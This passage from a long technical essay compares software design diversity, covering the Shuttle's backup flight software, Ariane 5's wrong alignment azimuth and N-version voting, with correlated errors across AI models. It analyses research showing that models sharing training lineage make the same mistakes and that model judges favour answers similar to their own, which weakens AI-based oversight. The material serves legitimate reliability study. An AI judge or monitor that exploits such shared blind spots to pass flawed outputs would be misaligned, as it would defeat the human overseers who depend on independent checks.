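That comparison is misleading, because the count treats an input on which two programs fail in the same way as one on which 18 fail. The number of failing pairs and triples that Ron and colleagues report implies that 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, while two others shared the remaining 10. Looking at an average pair of programs gives a different picture:

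| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which an average program failed, per million | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which an average pair both failed, per million | 13 | 57 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average program written by an AI agent failed about half as often as the average program written by a student, but the average pair of AI-written programs failed together more than four times as often as the average pair of student-written ones. Replacing two identical copies with two different programs would have reduced joint failures by a factor of about 54 for the students' programs but only about seven for the AI agents' programs.

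The main cause was a single mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three points is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

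Ron and colleagues also measured how closely the failures of each pair matched, using the correlation measure φ (phi). If two programs fail on proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of inputs,

φ = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

A φ of 1 means that two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, and a φ of zero means that they fail together as often as independence predicts. φ is undefined if either program never fails, which left 210 pairs, and 121 of these had a φ of exactly 1. Using different agents helped only slightly. Of the pairs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same agent. The figure was also 55% for pairs in different programming languages.

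Ron and colleagues still consider the result strong evidence that the method is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In 68% of the groups, the majority was never wrong.

Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average program failed on about 173 inputs and the average group of three on about 123, so voting removed less than a third of the failures instead of two-thirds.

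Voting helped even less against the mistake about circles. A program chosen at random had a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18 that failed on those 419 inputs. A group of three still had a 31% chance of failing on all of them, because two faulty programs outvote a correct one. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these inputs had a difficulty of 0.375. If the difficulty had been above one half, voting would have made failure more likely.

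The experiment covers one problem, which researchers have discussed in print for four decades. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so a repeat might give different totals. A single common mistake affects the results so much that the average pair in another experiment could do much better or worse.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covered many more problems. The researchers gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 AI models, which wrote solutions in five languages and in response to three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on a larger set of tests.

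They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members).

A program or group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 would mean that it didn't help at all. Effectiveness was 0.43 across all groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

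The choice of model mattered most. Three programs from the same model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups that included different models. Groups written in one language scored 0.37, compared with 0.44 for mixed languages, and changing the style of prompt made almost no difference. This fits Littlewood and Miller's theory, in which a change of method helps only if it changes which inputs are hard. Groups of three programs from the pair of models with the least correlated failures reached 0.59.

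Failures were highly correlated on both ordinary tests and edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Edge cases are where a backup is most likely to be needed. The researchers' score for joint failures, which would be zero if failures were independent, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But the score is the correlation φ multiplied by √(n − 1), where n is the number of tests, so it grows with n even if φ stays the same. Each problem had about 21 edge-case tests and only ten ordinary ones, which could account for much of the difference.

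No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98, because GPT-4.1-mini added more wrong votes than it corrected. The study left out the largest models of its time, so its reliability figures are probably too low for current systems. It is less clear whether stronger models fail more independently. In this study, their failures differed more from those of other models, but several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

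### Several versions or one better version

A project deciding whether to write several programs should compare several ordinary programs with one good one, rather than ask whether the programs would fail independently, because it could spend the same money on making one program better. Les Hatton made this comparison in a 1997 article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, and favoured several programs where a developer can afford them.

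Knight and Leveson's data support Hatton. Voting among three of the students' programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or by a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million, but an 18-fold improvement is still large and would be hard to achieve by testing one program. Early testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures, and those that remain are harder to find and less valuable to remove. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second program masked about 70% of the first program's failures.

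Hatton's argument holds only if voting becomes more valuable as the programs improve, which depends on how they improve. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1, and three voting programs are less than four times better than one. If better programming reduces the difficulty of those inputs to 0.01, voting becomes about 34 times better. But if it makes nine-tenths of the hard inputs completely safe and leaves the rest unchanged, voting is still less than four times better. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one program more easily than those that many programmers make. If so, voting could become less valuable as programs improve.

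The two AI studies give more support to the single good program. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests completed the million inputs without failing, whereas almost a third of the voting groups failed on 419 inputs. But somebody has to identify the good program in advance. The researchers could do so only because they had a reference program that gave the right answers, and a project with such a program would not need to write another. When nobody knows which program is best, voting protects against choosing a very bad one, but it does not guarantee a good result. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

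Cheap AI-written programs may therefore be more useful for testing than for voting. A random test had about a 4 in 10,000 chance of exposing the mistake about circles, so the 200 entry tests had only an 8% chance of catching it. About 11,000 tests would have had a 99% chance. Engineers could have run that many without a reference program by comparing the 48 programs with one another, since 30 of them did not share the mistake. They could then have investigated each disagreement, corrected the fault and used a single program. Neither this method nor voting would protect against a mistake that every program made.

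Aircraft makers have also disagreed about diverse software. Airbus used it on the A320, although Littlewood and colleagues note that the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 and relied on different processors instead, although separate teams worked on the software. Diverse software would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus's approach offers more protection against a mistake that only one team makes. Boeing's approach makes it more likely that somebody notices a wrong requirement, like the one behind the Flight 501 failure, before any team has programmed it.

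## Mistakes that separately written programs still share

Hiring a second team can keep a mistake out of one of the programs only if the mistake arises during the design and writing of the code. Many mistakes start elsewhere and reach every program, however strictly a project separates its teams.

### Where shared mistakes come from

One source of shared mistakes is a wrong or missing requirement. The SRI specification, for example, left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and this omission could have misled a second team too. Ambiguous requirements can also lead separate teams to the same mistake, so Knight and Leveson rewrote their specification before their experiment.

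Separately written programs can also share a wrong data value. Engineers usually write flight software for many missions and load it with figures for each one, such as the payload's mass. If they load the same wrong figure into two different programs, both will get the wrong answer even though their calculations are correct. A faulty sensor that both programs read causes a similar problem during flight, unless one program rejects the reading.

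Tools can also introduce mistakes. A faulty compiler can turn two correct programs into two incorrect ones. A shared test can fail to catch a mistake that both programs already contain, either because its expected answer is wrong or because it omits the conditions that would reveal the mistake.

Separately written programs can still make the same mistake if they share faulty data, sensor input or commands. In the 55 incidents that Prokop collected, the error originated in configurable data in 16% of cases, in sensor input in 15%, in commands in 11%, and in the code or logic in the other 58%. In 1965, for example, the Gemini 5 spacecraft landed 130 km short because of a wrong figure for the Earth's rotation. A second program using the same figure would have made the same error.

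Even the 58% includes many mistakes that a second team might repeat. In 40% of all the incidents, the software had no code for the situation, often because nobody had foreseen it. Only 18% were programming mistakes in the traditional sense. Prokop made these judgements in hindsight and calls several of them subjective. The percentages also don't measure how many incidents a backup would have prevented, since a different program sometimes handles bad input by luck. But the 18% includes Flight 501, where a second team could easily have made the same mistake, so separate code may help less than its cost suggests.

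### The test in which both programs were wrong

The Shuttle's BFS team saw two programs agree on a wrong answer. For the landing tests, Rockwell and Intermetrics wrote a separate simulation of the BFS in Fortran. They compared its results with the flight computer's and allowed only the last two bits of each 32-bit number to differ. For orbital flight, the team instead produced the expected results by running the BFS's own flight code in a simulator at Draper. Comparing results this way could reveal a mistake in combining the parts of the program, but not a wrong formula, because the same formula produced both sets of results.

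Comparing the BFS with PASS could reveal a wrong formula, because a different company had written PASS. The team began making these comparisons as it automated its analysis. To save money, it used all the applicable PASS data instead of producing its own, which Chevers calls "piggyback" mode. In one test case, the two programs' results matched very closely, but both were wrong.

Chevers does not identify the mistake, which could have been in the borrowed data or in a requirement that both programs followed. He writes that it would not have had a major impact on the flight. Afterwards the BFS team spot-checked more test cases and did some analysis of its own. This one case shows that such a test can miss shared mistakes, but not how often, because Chevers does not report how many other comparisons the team made.

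Agreement is weak evidence here because it can rule out only the mistakes that the two programs make separately. Suppose that each program has a 5% chance of making its own mistake in a test, and that there is a 1% chance of a mistake in the data they share. (These figures are invented.) Before the comparison, the chance that a given program's result is wrong is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%.

If the results match, and separate mistakes never produce the same wrong answer, then neither program has made a separate mistake. But the programs would match just as often with wrong shared data as with correct data, so the chance of a shared mistake is still 1%. Repeating the comparison a thousand times with the same data would not reduce that chance.

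But the BFS team had a good reason to share data. Early in testing, as many as five or six versions of the same parameters existed at NASA, Draper and Rockwell. The guidance and navigation programs were very sensitive to these values, and engineers spent a lot of time explaining small differences in results that came only from the inputs. Using one set of values avoids this work, but it also removes disagreements that could reveal a wrong value. It is safer to derive the inputs separately, compare them, investigate any differences, and only then run both programs on the agreed values.

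### What PASS and the BFS had in common

| Part of the system | What the two programs shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | the same IBM model, the AP-101 | the switching circuits that gave the BFS control |
| Code | some data definitions at the interface | the programs and the design of their operating systems |
| Language and tools | HAL/S, a language made for the Shuttle, and its compiler | later, the compiler version |
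| Requirements | most functions needed for ascent and entry | functions that the BFS left out |
| Developers | Rockwell and Draper helped to specify PASS and wrote much of the BFS | IBM wrote the PASS code |
| Mission data | one contractor prepared the data for both | the form in which each program used some values |
| Sensors | the same sensors | some rules for handling failed sensors |
| Testing | many test cases, the main laboratories and the outside verifier | the BFS "stress cases" |

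The shared requirements covered more than a list of functions. Tomayko describes three levels of requirements for PASS. NASA engineers wrote the two more general levels, and Rockwell wrote the most detailed one, after Draper had drafted some early examples. For each module, Rockwell specified the calculations, the inputs and outputs, and their precision and units. An IBM engineer complained that Rockwell went "way too far" by telling IBM how to do things as well as what to do.

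The companies behind much of the BFS had therefore already chosen many of the calculations in PASS. If Rockwell had misunderstood a piece of physics, the same error could have entered PASS through the requirements and the BFS through Rockwell's own work. Putting the programmers in separate buildings would not have prevented this, though there is no record that it happened.

The shared computers and compiler also carried some risk. NASA had extra instructions added to the AP-101's built-in set, and at least six of them did not work properly or performed poorly. Programmers can avoid an instruction they know is faulty, but an undiscovered fault could have affected all five computers.

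Intermetrics' *On the Performance of the HAL/S-FC Compiler* (1975) reports that IBM in Houston and Rockwell in Downey both used this compiler every day. By June 1975, people had filed 327 discrepancy reports against it and a related compiler, of which 260 were valid. In June 1983, days before the Shuttle's seventh flight, an IBM employee found an error in the latest release of the HAL/S-FC compiler. Programmers had already recompiled more than 200 flight modules with that release, all of which needed checking.

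The two programs later used separate versions of the compiler. The *HAL/S Compiler System Specification* (2005) covers version 32.0 for PASS and version 17.0 for the BFS. A new compiler error might then affect only one program, but both versions could still contain an older error.

None of Prokop's 55 incidents came from a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool. The incidents are not a random sample, and even if they were, these sources could still account for as much as about 5% of all such incidents. But requirements look like a much larger source of shared mistakes. Prokop concludes that a project paying for dissimilar software should start with different requirements and keep the work separate through testing, and that using a different software platform matters less.

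By 1993, according to the National Research Council, Intermetrics was the independent verifier of both Shuttle flight programs, PASS and the BFS. It had also written the compiler and about a third of the original BFS. Because Intermetrics knew both programs, it could notice where IBM and Rockwell had interpreted a requirement differently. But if Intermetrics misunderstood a requirement, it could approve the same mistake in both programs.

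### The data for each mission

Before each flight, an operations contractor added many values, called I-Loads, to the Shuttle's software. They covered the planned ascent and descent, the winds, the payload's mass and the particular orbiter's characteristics. Some changed as late as launch day. PASS sent some of the launch-day wind figures to the BFS, so a wrong figure from the ground could reach both programs.

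Staff from IBM and Rockwell independently built the software loads and compared them bit by bit with the contractor's. This could catch a mistake in assembling a load, but not a wrong value that everyone had started from.

It is hard to judge how well NASA guarded against wrong values. In the executive summary of its 1993 report, published by the National Academies Press, the committee listed the preparation of mission-specific software and data among the subjects it investigated, but it stated in a footnote that it had not considered how I-Loads were determined, controlled, tested or assured. The committee therefore seems to have looked at how the contractor put the loads together, but not at how anyone established that the numbers were right. That left a gap in its review where separate code gave little protection against errors.

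Separate code can still help when correct data exposes a mistake in one program. Orr describes a coding error introduced into PASS for the fifth flight. It had no effect until the I-Loads for a much later mission allowed the faulty code to run. A crew found it in the simulator in March 1987, before it could affect a flight. Orr judges that engaging the BFS would have worked. If the I-Loads had been wrong, switching to the BFS would have helped only if it did not use the same values.

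### Ariane 5 flight VA241

A wrong value of this kind sent an Ariane 5 off course on 25 January 2018 as it carried two commercial communications satellites from French Guiana. Within seconds of lift-off, the rocket was flying about 20 degrees off its planned direction, according to Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course* (2018).

Arianespace, the launch company, asked ESA to set up an independent commission, which reported four weeks later. According to the published conclusions (Arianespace, 2018), both inertial reference systems needed an alignment azimuth of 70 degrees for this mission, but the specification gave 90 degrees, the usual value for launches of this type. The standard quality checks missed the mistake. The launcher and its flight program "operated perfectly". ESA gave the same explanation in March, so the cause is well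 established.

An azimuth is an angle measured from north, and Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* describes the launch azimuth as in effect a compass heading. The alignment azimuth apparently set the direction from which the inertial units measured headings. Suppose the flight program was set to fly due east, at 90 degrees, and to treat 70 degrees as the units' reference direction. It would steer 20 degrees to the right of the units' reference direction. If that direction was actually 90 degrees, the rocket would fly at 110 degrees, 20 degrees south of east.

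The final orbit fits this explanation. Ignoring the Earth's rotation, a launch from latitude *L* at azimuth *A* gives an orbit whose inclination *i*, or tilt to the equator, follows from

cos *i* = sin *A* × cos *L*.

The launch site is about 5 degrees north of the equator, so a launch due east gives an inclination of about 5 degrees, and a launch on a heading of 110 degrees gives about 21. Seradata notes that the upper stage was due to reduce the inclination slightly, and Arianespace reported an inclination of 20 degrees instead of the planned 3. The orbit's highest and lowest points were close to their targets, and the satellites used their own propulsion to correct the remaining error.

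Differently written SRI software would almost certainly not have helped. Two programs given an azimuth of 90 degrees would both have aligned to it, and their outputs would have matched throughout the flight. A check for unreasonable values would have accepted 90 degrees because it was the usual value. The units' own sensors could not have exposed the mistake either, because 90 degrees is a valid reference direction, even though the flight program required a different one.

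Separately prepared data might have helped. If two groups had each worked out the azimuth from the mission plan, and one had arrived at 70 degrees and the other at 90, they would have noticed the conflict before launch. Two values are enough on the ground, because engineers can delay the launch while they find out which is right. But both groups might have assumed the usual value, in which case comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

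Comparing the units' azimuth with the one the flight program expected would have been cheaper and more dependable. The commission recommended more consistency checks. ESA also wanted better end-to-end checks, especially of a few parameters that the simulator test before each launch did not verify "because of their nature". The alignment azimuth was apparently one of them. Before Flight 501, too, engineers had simulated the complete flight without the part that contained the mistake.

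### Which design can catch which mistake

Giving each program its own requirements and data offers the widest protection, but it makes the programs harder to compare. Two programs that use different methods will produce slightly different answers even when both are correct, so engineers have to set a limit on the difference they accept. A tighter limit catches smaller mistakes but causes more false alarms. The programs also serve the same mission, so a mistake in the mission's basic plan can reach both sets of requirements.

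In the table below, a design "catches" a mistake if at least one unit still gives the right answer, or if the units' outputs differ, which shows that something is wrong. Detecting a difference may be enough before launch, but in flight the vehicle or its crew must also determine which unit to trust.

| Source of the fault | Identical copies | Separate code, one specification | Separate code, requirements and data |
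|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault in one computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding slip by one team | No | Yes, in most cases | Yes, in most cases |
| Problem that many programmers get wrong | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, and more often if the methods differ |
| Wrong or missing requirement | No | Only by luck | Often, unless both sets of requirements repeat it |
| Wrong mission data | No | Only if one program rejects or does not use the value | Often, if different people derive the values |
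| Faulty sensor that every unit reads | No | Only if one program rejects the reading | Only if one program rejects the reading or has another sensor |
| Fault in a compiler or processor design | No | Only if the tools or processors differ, or one program avoids the fault | Only if the tools or processors differ, or one program avoids the fault |
| Wrong expected answer in a test | No | Only if one program gives a different answer | Often, if each program also has its own tests |

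## Shared training data and model lineage

PASS and the BFS had different code but shared requirements, mission data and computers. Two AI models can have much more in common, because their behaviour comes mostly from training data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Another model, called the teacher, may have generated some of those examples.

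### Five ways two models can be related

| Relation | What the two models share | Nearest equivalent in flight software |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different prompts | everything except their instructions | a copy |
| Same base model, different fine-tuning | most of what they learned from the original text | a copy that another team has modified |
| One trained on the other's outputs | whatever the outputs pass on | a second program whose authors treated the first one's results as correct |
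| Same company, separate base models | probably much of the data, methods and staff | a second program from the same firm |
| Different companies | much public text and similar training methods | a second program by a separate team with the same textbooks |

Running the same weights under two prompts is closest to Ariane 5's two SRIs. The outputs can still differ, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much such copies add. When researchers ran the same model several times on 50 forecasting questions, the correlation between the runs' errors averaged 0.68. If *N* forecasters all have an error correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

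N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies with a correlation of 0.68, this gives about 1.4, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1.5. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, at 70.2%.

Two models fine-tuned from one base model can also remain near-copies of each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which apparently builds on the other and can also read images. The two models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

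When a model is trained on another model's outputs, any mistake the other model consistently makes appears in the training data as the right answer, even though the two have separate weights and may have different designs. The Shuttle's BFS team took a similar risk when it used PASS data to test its own program.

Models from different companies are the closest equivalent to separately written programs, but they may still share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two, but such close agreement suggests a common origin that neither company has disclosed.

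### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. To find out whether they share weaknesses, researchers have to subtract the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

Suppose that two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-choice questions correctly. Both are right on 860 and both are wrong on 60, so their results match on 92% of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 810 and both wrong on 10, which is 82%. A measure called error consistency gives the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

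k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

Like φ, the measure used for the AI-written programs, *k* is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. If each model had been 50% accurate, they would have matched on 50% of questions by chance, and the same 92% match rate would give a *k* of 0.84.

Error consistency does not measure whether two wrong answers are the same, so Kim and colleagues measured this separately. If the models in the example chose the same wrong option on 36 of their 60 shared failures, their agreement would be 60%. Models that chose at random among the three wrong options would agree on a third of their shared failures. Matching errors matter for voting because two identical wrong answers can outvote a right one, whereas a disagreement at least shows that some answer is wrong.

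In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) combined both ideas in a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It counts matching answers, right or wrong, and can also use the probability each model gives to every option. The models in the example match on 860 + 36 = 896 questions, and independent models would match on about 813. Based only on the chosen answers, CAPA is therefore (0.896 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.44.

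### The same wrong answers from different companies

Kim and colleagues used existing answers from two public leaderboards. On one, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-choice questions. On average, two models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs there agreed on 42% of shared errors, compared with an expected 13%.

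They then estimated how much each kind of similarity raised agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. Their estimates imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

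In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, only 0.3% would have received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the models' mistakes don't account for the whole gap. But the result does show that being ranked by a different model did little to help an applicant whom one model had ranked low.

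Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that models built from one another would not distort the result. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on two sets of questions. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

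A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows the effect on voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

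Evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlations between their errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Because the models might have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, Spiro repeated the analysis without the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

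But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome, which makes errors correlate even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half the questions turn out yes and that two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

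(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two of Spiro's three correlations are almost exactly what random guessers would produce in this example. The correlations therefore cannot show that the models shared a flaw, even though the models did much better than random guessers. Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. The average of the three forecasts would still be about 11 points too high.

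Spiro suggests that the models may be alike because their developers use overlapping internet text and similar architectures and methods of training on human feedback. The study could not separate these causes. It also found that human forecasters before ChatGPT's release tended to err on the same topics as the models, which could have learned this bias from human writing. That comparison is weak evidence because it covered only five topics.

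### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models might also agree on errors because some questions are hard for everyone or have one very tempting wrong option. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same leaderboard data. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

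P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The calculation treated every answer option as a separate item, so it also allowed for tempting wrong options. This considerably reduced the correlations that earlier methods had found, and some became slightly negative.

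This result undermines the earlier studies less than it first appears to, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a sample shares a blind spot, the method treats the question as hard and attributes the shared errors to difficulty instead of correlation between the models. Jo and colleagues showed this by starting with OpenAI's models alone, which appeared almost uncorrelated, and then adding models from other companies, which revealed the correlation among OpenAI's models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation.

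They left the question open for Helm. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that matched developers and model families more closely than subject or overall accuracy, and they concluded that at least some of the similarity there was real.

Goel and colleagues had found that question difficulty had only a slight influence, but they were testing whether models were more alike on harder questions. Jo and colleagues instead changed the amount of agreement expected on every question.

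In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, separate programs fail together because some inputs are more difficult than others. A second model that fails on the same hard questions is therefore a poor backup, even if the questions' difficulty, rather than shared lineage, explains the failures. A model with a different lineage could help only where the difficulty comes from a certain kind of training.

Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for these measurements, because they make correct answers look like shared mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the keys in a four-choice test are wrong and that two models make independent errors. If both models are 70% accurate, they will appear to give the same wrong answer on 38% of the questions where both are marked wrong, slightly above the expected 33%. If both are 90% accurate, the figure rises to 68%, because better models make fewer real mistakes and the faulty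 keys account for a larger share of their apparent ones.

Faulty answer keys could therefore explain some of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agreed more often. They cannot easily explain why models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than other models of similar accuracy, since every model was graded against the same keys. They also do not explain shared mistakes on tasks that researchers can check independently. For example, the mistake about circles in 18 AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment was a real error in geometry.

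In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6, five times on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how popular each wrong option was. The average pair still gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicted. However, the baseline used each model's overall error rate, so it did not fully account for questions that were hard for all models.

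Their comparison between pairs of models is more informative. They collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses from two models together. The combined file shrinks more if the texts share patterns. They adjusted this measure to remove the effect of similar character frequencies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs.

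Difficulty alone does not easily explain this gap, because all the models faced the same questions and the relationship remained after Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy. Similarity in the meaning of the responses made almost no difference to excess agreement. The relationship with text patterns was weak (rank correlation −0.22), though it had the same sign on all ten sets. They did not test whether lineage caused this relationship. An outsider can use this method to compare models without knowing how their developers trained them.

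### Why accurate models can also fail differently

The code study by Nogueira and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes. On ordinary tests, the study's score for joint failures was 0.80 for programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least correlated pair of models, and 2.40 for programs from two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that stronger models had more distinct failures.

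The two findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues asked whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two weak models fail together on 200 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 80 of them, while two strong models fail together on 20 and give the same wrong answer on 14. The share of joint failures with matching answers rises from 40% to 70%, even though joint failures fall by 90%. The strong pair gives the same wrong answer much less often, but when both of its models fail, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the failure.

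The score for joint failures also tends to be lower when one program is much better than the other. Suppose a weak program fails five of ten tests and a strong program fails only one, which the weak program also fails. Their score is 1.0, while two programs that fail the same five tests score 3.0. GPT-OSS was considerably stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 80% of its retained programs fully correct compared with 45%, so unequal ability may explain part of their low score.

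The tasks also differ: unlike programming problems, multiple-choice questions offer every model the same tempting wrong answers. The code study took its expected outputs from human-written reference programs and checked its tests against three of them for each problem, so its expected answers were probably wrong less often than those in a large question bank. Failures in code may still be less varied than they appear. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand, they often found the same underlying mistake behind different patterns of failed tests.

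### Judges and related models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine such judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models whose answers were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge were often good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained.

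In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors can cause this. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer would have been wrong. In their data, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

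Bias can also arise when there is no single right answer. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then used each teacher's answers to train separate copies of two smaller models, the students. The three teachers then judged pairs of students against each other. The researchers measured how much more often a student won when its own teacher was the judge than when the other student's teacher was. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the leakage score is 20%, because 60 is 20% above 50, the average of the two.

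For students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on the model Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
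| As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Passing the training data through an intermediate model hardly reduced the bias, so a judge can favour a model two generations removed from it. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different series from the same company, reduced the bias much more. Some of that reduction may be because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker judge and may apply its preferences less consistently.

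The score detects only differences between two judges. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which could mean that neither favoured its own student, or that the two judges' preferences were so similar that each favoured both students.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three teachers a student came from 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was 23.6% when students were trained on the teacher's written answers, but 5.2% when they were trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers.

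### Traits passed on through generated data

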